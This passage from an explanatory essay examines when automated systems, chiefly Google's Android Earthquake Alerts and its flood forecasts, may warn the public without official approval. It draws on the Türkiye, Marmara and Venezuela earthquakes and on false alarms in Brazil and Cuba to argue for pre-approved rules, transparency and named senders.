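Feeds also leave out some information people need. Kauai County published its instructions about returning home in news releases on its website, so a chatbot that read only the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's messages would have missed them. A county could fix this by also publishing its evacuation instructions, and the notice that ends them, as CAP messages.

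Where no feed exists, a chatbot should at least name the right authority. The sources it usually cites may not help it do this. African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* found that five organisations received 40.3% of the verifiable citations in AI answers about African crises, with UNICEF first. UNICEF is a reasonable source on a humanitarian crisis, but it doesn't issue flood warnings for a district in Malawi. A developer could direct people to the right authority using the international Register of Alerting Authorities, which lists the bodies each country recognises, but would still have to check the phone number and radio frequency with someone in the country.

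## When may a machine alert people without waiting for an official?

A machine should alert people by itself when the danger will reach them before an official could read and approve the message. This is nearly always the case for earthquakes but rarely for river floods. Even for an earthquake, somebody has to decide beforehand what will trigger an alert and what instructions it will contain. Google makes these decisions for Android phones in most of the world.

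### Seconds of notice

An earthquake begins at one point on a fault and sends out two main kinds of wave. Primary waves (P-waves) travel at about four miles (6.4 km) a second and do little harm, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). Secondary waves (S-waves), which cause most of the shaking, travel at about 3 to 3.5 km a second (Simon, 2026, *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*). Sensors near the source can detect the P-waves, and an electronic message can then overtake the S-waves. Such an alert isn't a prediction, because the earthquake has already started.

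The lead time at any place is its distance from the source divided by the S-wave speed, minus the time between the start of the earthquake and the alert's arrival. If an alert reaches phones six seconds after the earthquake begins and the S-waves travel at 3.5 km a second, people within 21 km of the source will not get the alert before the S-waves arrive.

| | 30 km from the source | 150 km from the source |
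|---|---|---|
| P-waves arrive after | 4.7 seconds | 23.4 seconds |
| S-waves arrive after | 8.6 seconds | 42.9 seconds |
| Lead time with an automatic alert | 2.6 seconds | 36.9 seconds |
| If an official takes a minute to approve it | Alert comes 57 seconds late | Alert comes 23 seconds late |

Even the automatic alert gives no warning to people within 21 km of the source, because the S-waves travel that far in six seconds. If an official took a minute to approve the alert, the radius without warning would grow to 231 km and include most of the places where a moderate earthquake does damage.

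People farther from an earthquake get more warning but usually need it less. Very large earthquakes are the exception because they can make buildings collapse more than 100 km away, but they are also the hardest to measure in time. A long fault can take a minute or more to finish breaking, and until it does, nobody knows how big the earthquake will be. Software that alerts people before then may mistake a catastrophic earthquake for a small one, but waiting for a better estimate uses up the warning time.

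### Approving the rule instead of the alert

ShakeAlert sends earthquake alerts on the American west coast without an official reading them first, but USGS decided in advance which sensors to trust and how much shaking justifies an alert. The official phone alerts require an estimated magnitude of at least 5 and go only to places where people should feel at least light shaking. Japan's Meteorological Agency has used a similar approach since 2007. Its computers warn the public when at least two stations have detected an earthquake and the expected shaking passes a level the Agency has set.

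In both countries a public body has already made the decision, and the machine carries it out. People also know whom to blame when an alert is wrong. After ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada, members of Congress knew which agency to question.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts looks much like an official warning to the person holding the phone, but Google sets the thresholds, writes the messages and chooses the countries. In California, Oregon and Washington, Google only delivers alerts that ShakeAlert generates from 1,675 seismic sensors, according to its *Android early earthquake warnings*. Elsewhere, including the other American states, it relies on its own detection. A driver who crosses from California into Nevada therefore moves from an official warning service to a private one without changing anything on her phone.

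### How phones detect an earthquake

Every smartphone contains an accelerometer, the sensor that lets the screen rotate when someone turns the phone. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, explain how the company uses this sensor.

A phone takes part when it is plugged in and lying still. If its software detects a sudden movement that could be a P-wave or an S-wave, it sends the measurements and an approximate location to Google's servers. One phone's report isn't enough, since someone may have bumped the table, so the servers check whether the timing and positions of reports from many phones fit waves spreading from a single source. When the fit is good enough, the system declares an earthquake and estimates its position, its magnitude and how strongly the ground will shake in each area.

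The type of alert depends on the expected shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, which measures intensity at a particular place. At level 3 some people indoors notice a vibration like a passing lorry. At level 5 nearly everyone feels the shaking and unstable objects fall over. Google sends alerts only for earthquakes with an estimated magnitude of 4.5 or more.

| Alert | Expected intensity | What the phone does |
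|---|---|---|
| Be Aware | 3–4 | Shows an ordinary notification, which stays silent in Do Not Disturb mode |
| Be Ready | 4, in a significant earthquake | May override Do Not Disturb |
| Take Action | 5 or more | Fills the screen, plays a loud sound and overrides Do Not Disturb |

Google's accounts from 2025 describe only the top and bottom alert levels, so Be Ready, the middle level, is a recent addition. Google's *Android Earthquake Alerts System*, a presentation for California's emergency office, says that phones that received the milder alert can get the stronger one if the estimated magnitude rises. A phone that gets the message after the shaking has passed shows neither alert.

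The magnitude estimate therefore determines both who gets an alert and whether it can wake them.

### Türkiye, 6 February 2023

At 4:17 a.m. a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Türkiye. It and a second large earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. Google's earthquake warning system was running and should have sent a Take Action alert to about 10 million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the first earthquake's epicentre, giving some of them 35 seconds' warning. It sent 469 of these alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

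The system had detected the earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. About half a million people got the milder Be Aware alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was set to Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts.

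Other methods did better, at least in theory. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes a simulation of the same earthquakes using a standard algorithm and a dense network of seismic stations. The simulation produced an alert after four seconds, with an early magnitude estimate of about 7. The estimate was still too low, but the simulated alerts gave badly shaken areas up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning because they went to everyone who should feel even weak or light shaking. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* suggests that using phones was not in itself the problem. It reports that the Earthquake Network app, which also detects earthquakes with phones but has to be installed, could give up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking that morning.

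Google changed its algorithm and ran the first earthquake through it again. The new version generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The rerun shows that the engineers repaired the fault they had found. It's weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform in the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew the right answer for this one.

Google's delay in admitting the failure is harder to excuse. In 2023 it told the BBC that the system had "performed well", although BBC reporters had spent months in the earthquake zone without finding anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. The figures came out in July 2025, more than two years after the disaster. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated that it had taken so long. In the meantime, any government deciding whether to pay for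 its own seismic network might have assumed that Google's system worked well in large earthquakes.

### The false alarm in Brazil

Early on 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro falsely warned of an earthquake at sea, 55 km from the coastal town of Ubatuba. 9to5Google reported that the notification gave a magnitude of up to 5.5. Neither Brazil's seismometers, which can detect magnitudes below 2, nor the international networks had recorded anything, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Sergio Fontes, who coordinates the national network, thought Google might have calibrated the system badly for Brazil.

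Google apologised, switched off its alerts in Brazil and began an investigation. It said the system was "not designed to replace any other official alert system". Switching off the alerts carried little risk in Brazil, where strong earthquakes are rare. In Türkiye or the Philippines, the same response to a false alarm could leave millions of people without warning of a real earthquake.

### Three false alerts in 1,279

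Google's engineers reported in *Science* in July 2025 that their system had detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*). About 60 of these a month were large enough for alerts, and phones in 98 countries received about 18 million alerts a month.

By March 2024 the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. That is a low rate, about one in 430, but an alert counted as false only if there was no earthquake at all. The first earthquake of February 2023 therefore counts as a success, because it was real and the system sent an alert.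 The Brazilian false alarm isn't included because it happened 11 months after the count ended.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate, or how often real earthquakes happen. Three false alerts in about three years across 98 countries is very roughly one per country per century. At that rate, almost every alert would be real in a country with an alert-sized earthquake every year, but about half would be false in a country with one per century. Kerns (2026), in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*, reports that Google expanded the system in October 2026 from 98 countries and regions to more than 200. Some of the new ones, such as Guatemala, have frequent earthquakes, but the overall false-alert rate can't show how reliable alerts will be in those where earthquakes are rare.

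Its alerts look less timely in users' feedback. Of the alert recipients who gave feedback, 85% felt shaking, but only 36% said the alert came before it. Another 28% said it came during the shaking, and 23% said it came afterwards.

### The Marmara earthquake, April 2025

On 23 April 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 km from Istanbul. Conditions were unusually good for a phone network because it was lunchtime and the coast is crowded. Within 30 km of the epicentre, 560 phones reacted, while the Turkish authorities had two seismic stations there. Google's system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds, sooner than the stations could have. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the system had taken 15.6 seconds to issue its first alert for a Nepalese earthquake in 2023 and 18.3 seconds for one in the Philippines.

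Mousavi and colleagues say the alerts reached more than 16 million users. In July 2025, Stogaitis had given lower figures for the same earthquake: over 11 million alerts, with the first sent after 8.0 seconds. Neither account explains the difference.

The later study's main result is that 90% of the people in the shaken area could have had a timely alert, and that 99% of the alerted population was in places that did shake. Both percentages count everyone living in the alerted areas, about 36 million people, as if each had an Android phone that was switched on and online. They also apply to the Be Aware alert, which is for weak shaking. Half of those people would have had at least 56 seconds' notice, but mostly of shaking that was no danger to them.

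However, about 8 million people experienced stronger shaking, of intensity 5 or more, and should have received a Take Action alert. Only about 117,000 of them, or 1%, were in places that got one, and it arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. The system's highest magnitude estimate was 6.04, slightly below the true 6.2, and that small error left nearly all the badly shaken towns outside the Take Action area.

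Most of those 8 million people had already received the Be Aware alert, which was useful at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night it would largely have failed to wake people, and that judging the system mainly by its Be Aware alerts hides serious gaps. The failure to wake people had been the most important weakness in 2023, and the new algorithm had not fixed it. The Be Ready alert might reduce the problem by waking people when the estimate is mid-range, although it would also wake more people for minor tremors.

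An early estimate that is too low can also delay an alert, as happened in Istanbul. The first estimate, magnitude 4.8, produced a smaller alert area, and the system didn't finish enlarging it until 17 seconds after the earthquake began. At 3.5 km a second, the S-waves needed about 21 seconds to reach the city, so an alert sent in the first six seconds could have given about 15 seconds' notice instead of the roughly five that Istanbul got.

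The alerts may even have interfered with the sensors. An aftershock struck two minutes later, which one Turkish agency put at magnitude 5.9 and others at 4.7 or 5.3. Google's system estimated 4.1 and sent no alert. Mousavi and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that people had picked up their phones after the first alert, since a handheld phone measures shaking poorly. Waves from the first earthquake were also still passing through the area.

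### Venezuela, June 2026

Venezuela has no earthquake warning system of its own. On the evening of 24 June 2026, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the country. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake, the country's strongest since 1900, followed about 39 seconds later. More than 2,000 people died.

Google says that phones detected the first P-waves within three seconds and that the first warnings went out six seconds later. The system treated the overlapping earthquakes as one large event and widened the alert area as it grew. According to the company, alerts reached 11.4 million people between a few seconds and two minutes before the shaking, including nearly 1.4 million who received Take Action alerts. José Flores, who was driving his family through Caracas, told reporters his wife's phone sounded six seconds before the ground began to move.

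This is the best evidence so far that the system can give a loud warning of a very large earthquake. In 2023 it sent fewer than 9,000 Take Action alerts for two such earthquakes in Türkiye. But the published accounts don't include the number of Venezuelans who should have received a Take Action alert, so nobody can tell whether 1.4 million was most of them or a small part.

| Earthquake | People who should have had a Take Action alert | Take Action alerts |
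|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, February 2023 (first earthquake) | About 10 million | 469 |
| Marmara, April 2025 | About 8 million | For about 117,000 people, all late |
| Venezuela, June 2026 | No figure given | Nearly 1.4 million |

The detection times, the count of three false alerts and all the numbers in the table come from Google or from people who work on the system. The outside checks have been the Brazilian seismologists' records, the BBC's search for people who had been warned, and the public earthquake catalogues. Google's researchers deserve credit for publishing the unflattering Marmara figure, but outsiders can't measure the system's performance unless the company releases the data.

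### Did the alerts save lives?

The alerts probably saved some people in Venezuela, but nobody has shown how many. Simon, writing for Harvard University, says "perhaps several hundred people" but gives no method. The co-developer Mostafa Mousavi is a professor at Harvard. Five days after the earthquakes, The Next Web wrote that it was too soon to know.

In an interview for Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi said his team measures whether an alert was useful through the survey built into the alerts and what people post on social media. In the Venezuelan videos, a phone sounds, people run outside, and 20 or 30 seconds later the shaking starts. The videos are good evidence that the warnings came in time for those people. They don't show how many others had no warning, since people who died couldn't post, or whether the people who ran out would have been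 hurt indoors. WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026) describes a writer in Caracas who got outside before he felt anything, but his family's house wasn't damaged.

An alert can also hurt people. At least 359 people were injured in the Istanbul earthquake of April 2025, most of them because of panic rather than damage to buildings. *Fall patterns and outcomes after a moderate urban earthquake without structural collapse* found that all the recorded injuries it examined came from people's own movements, including falls on stairs and jumps from a height. The study doesn't show whether alerts caused any of those jumps or prevented others. In about 21% of responses to the survey in Android's alerts, users reported that they had dropped, taken cover and held on, which is the standard advice. But the survey was voluntary, and people in hospital with injuries were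 less likely to answer it.

Researchers could better judge whether alerts prevent injuries by comparing people in the same damaged buildings who did and didn't receive one in time. Android runs on about 70% of the world's smartphones, so most large buildings would contain both groups. A study would have to allow for differences in income and age between them, but it would still be better evidence than a collection of videos. In its presentation for California, Google claims that early warnings can prevent more than half of earthquake injuries. It cites "studies" without naming any, so the claim should carry little weight until somebody makes this comparison.

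### Floods leave time to ask

Google also publishes river flood forecasts up to seven days ahead on a public website called Flood Hub. In 2024 its researchers reported in *Nature* that, on rivers without gauges, their model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were at least as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates.

With three days' notice, an agency that spends two hours checking the forecast uses less than 3% of the lead time, and its staff can add local knowledge and start opening shelters.

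Any official can see Google's flood forecasts in Flood Hub, and agencies can ask for the data in a format their own software can use. In India the company has worked since 2018 with the Central Water Commission, the national body that forecasts floods, and in Bangladesh with the Water Development Board. Both sides benefit, because the agencies have river measurements that improve the forecasts and Google has the computers to map where the water will go. But Google also alerts the public directly, through Search, Maps and notifications on Android phones. Lack of time is a strong reason to send earthquake alerts without waiting for an official, but it does little to justify sending flood notifications before the agency has had a chance to act.

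It would be better to tell the agency at once and agree on a deadline for its reply. Suppose a forecast at noon on Monday shows a village flooding at noon on Thursday, and leaving takes 12 hours in daylight. If the agency hasn't responded by Tuesday evening, Google could, where the law allows, send the village a notification labelled as an unofficial forecast. People would still have all of Wednesday to leave. This protects them if the agency is understaffed or unresponsive, and it gives a working agency more than a day to send its own warning first.

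Flash floods fall between these cases. When a river rises as fast as the Guadalupe did in Texas in 2025, there is time for an official to approve an alert quickly, but not to search for someone authorized to approve it. The public authority can instead approve a rule beforehand, as with earthquakes, so that sirens in the valley sound automatically when two upstream gauges rise together. A company working only from a regional forecast shouldn't send automatic alerts, because a forecast of heavy rain is far less certain than a measured rise in the river.

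### Official channels only

In August 2026, after phones across Cuba warned of an earthquake that never happened, the country's chief seismologist, Enrique Diego Arango Arias, called the alert totally false. He said people should rely on official channels, and that his service had 24 stations watching for earthquakes in real time and would always be the first to alert the public, according to ABC Color's *Una alerta telefónica de sismo en Cuba es desmentida* (2026). The pro-government website Cubadebate suggested that Google's system might be the cause.

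A false earthquake alert in Cuba sent old people in Havana down the stairs with walking frames during a power cut. Google denied having detected an earthquake or sent any alert there. 14ymedio's *Fue Etecsa, no Google, quien emitió la falsa alerta sísmica* recounts that Juventud Técnica, a state magazine, examined the messages and found that they matched a format mobile networks use for earthquake and tsunami warnings. Three days after the alert, the state telephone company, Etecsa, admitted that its own specialists had sent it by mistake while testing the network. ACN's *Aclaración de Etecsa sobre falsa alerta de terremoto* reproduces the company's apology.

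So a ban on private alerts would not have spared Cubans this false alarm. The case for a ban is stronger in a country like Japan, where a fast official network already reaches every kind of phone. A second alert there would add little warning, and if it gave a different magnitude, people might spend their few seconds comparing the two. An official service can also teach people what to do through regular drills, as in Mexico City, which a company with no staff in the country can hardly organise.

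The position fails where the official channel has no alert to send. Few countries have their own early-warning system, though the count varies with the definition. Simon counts seven government systems, and WTOP News, citing USGS, names eight places. People in Venezuela would have received no alert on 24 June if alerts could come only through official channels.

### A supplement where an official system exists

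Google describes its service as a supplement to government-run alerts. On the American west coast, for example, the public agency detects the earthquake and decides who should hear about it, and Android provides another way to reach them, so users get one magnitude and one instruction.

Phones could also help with detection if, as Mousavi and colleagues propose, their reports were combined with data from seismic stations. Phones were quicker off the Marmara coast because far more of them were nearby, but stations would usually be quicker in thinly populated areas or far out to sea. Their errors also tend to have different causes. A thunderstorm that rattles thousands of phones, for example, is unlikely to register as an earthquake on a buried seismometer. An official service that received both kinds of data could have noticed within seconds that no station near Ubatuba had recorded shaking.

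Running Google's system alongside the official one without connecting them is dangerous. If the official system estimates magnitude 7 and Google's estimates 4.9, one phone may display an instruction to get under a table while another shows a quiet notification. Where a reliable official alert exists, Android should carry that alert and send its own detections to the agency as evidence. It should send its own alert only if the official system has failed and the agency agreed to this in advance.

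### A substitute where there is none

Google says it doesn't want to replace official systems, but in a country without one, its alerts in effect serve as the warning system. The case for allowing this is that people would otherwise get no warning, and most of the precautions take little effort. By the cost-loss rule, spending a minute under a table is worthwhile even if the chance of dangerous shaking is small. But the Istanbul injuries are a reason to count the risk that people will hurt themselves reacting to an alert, especially on upper floors, where they may try to run or jump.

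Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, raised a longer-term objection with the BBC, asking whether some places would decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". A finance minister could easily reason this way, since seismic stations are expensive and the phones are free to the state. The country would then depend on a service that the company can switch off, as it did in Brazil, and that collects little data in places where few people live. This is a good reason to keep building public networks, but not to withhold alerts from people who may wait 20 years for a public network.

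### What each arrangement needs

An official system that sends automatic alerts mainly needs published rules and regular tests. A private system needs more safeguards, because residents can't vote out its managers. It needs the most where it is the only service, because no official alert will warn people about the hazards it misses.

Officials have no time to approve an alert once an earthquake starts, so the state has to approve automatic alerts in advance. Its agreement with the operator should set the alert thresholds, the languages, who may suspend the alerts and whom each side calls at night. It should also set the safety advice. "Drop, cover and hold on" suits an office block built to a modern code, but getting out may be safer in a mud-brick house with a door two steps away. Local engineers are better placed to judge this than an operator such as Google. Google's partnership with USGS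 and California, which dates from 2020, shows that such cooperation is practical.

A government with a good network has sound reasons to refuse. If a government without one refuses, its people lose a warning and get nothing in return. A company should still obey the law there, but it should say publicly that the government asked it to stop, so residents know whom to question. Where no government functions, a regional seismological centre or a university could at least review the thresholds.

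A company should send alerts without an official's approval only when approval would take longer than the lead time, sensors have measured an event that has already begun, and the advice would do little harm if the alert were wrong. Earthquake shaking meets all three conditions. A river flood three days away does not meet the first two, and an order to evacuate a town ahead of a wildfire does not meet the third.

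For every damaging earthquake, the company should publish how many people should have received each level of alert, how many got it before the shaking, how many got it late and how many got nothing. It should also report false alerts, in total and by country. Two months seems a fair limit for publishing these figures, since USGS needed 40 days to publish its preliminary findings on the Nevada alert. After the Turkish earthquakes, publication took 29 months. An independent seismologist should be able to check the figures against the raw data.

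**An automatic alert should name its sender.** Cubans blamed Google for an alert it hadn't sent, and people elsewhere may think a Google alert came from their government. The instruction should still come first, because people who feel shaking need to know what to do before they need to know who sent the alert. A line below it, such as "Automatic alert from Google, not from the government," is enough. An official alert should name its agency as clearly and use a different sound.

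Google should correct false alarms quickly. Under the rules in its presentation, if a phone's owner ignores an alert for four minutes, the phone replaces it with a notice that an earthquake occurred. After a false alarm, that would be a second false message unless Google withdrew the alert first. The company checks its detections against earthquake catalogues and reports from people who search for information. The duty seismologist at a national seismic network can often tell sooner that the ground hasn't moved, and should therefore have a direct line to Google and the right to trigger a correction. The correction should go to every phone that got the alert, and after a Take Action alert it should be loud enough for people standing in the street to hear: "There was no earthquake. You can go back inside."
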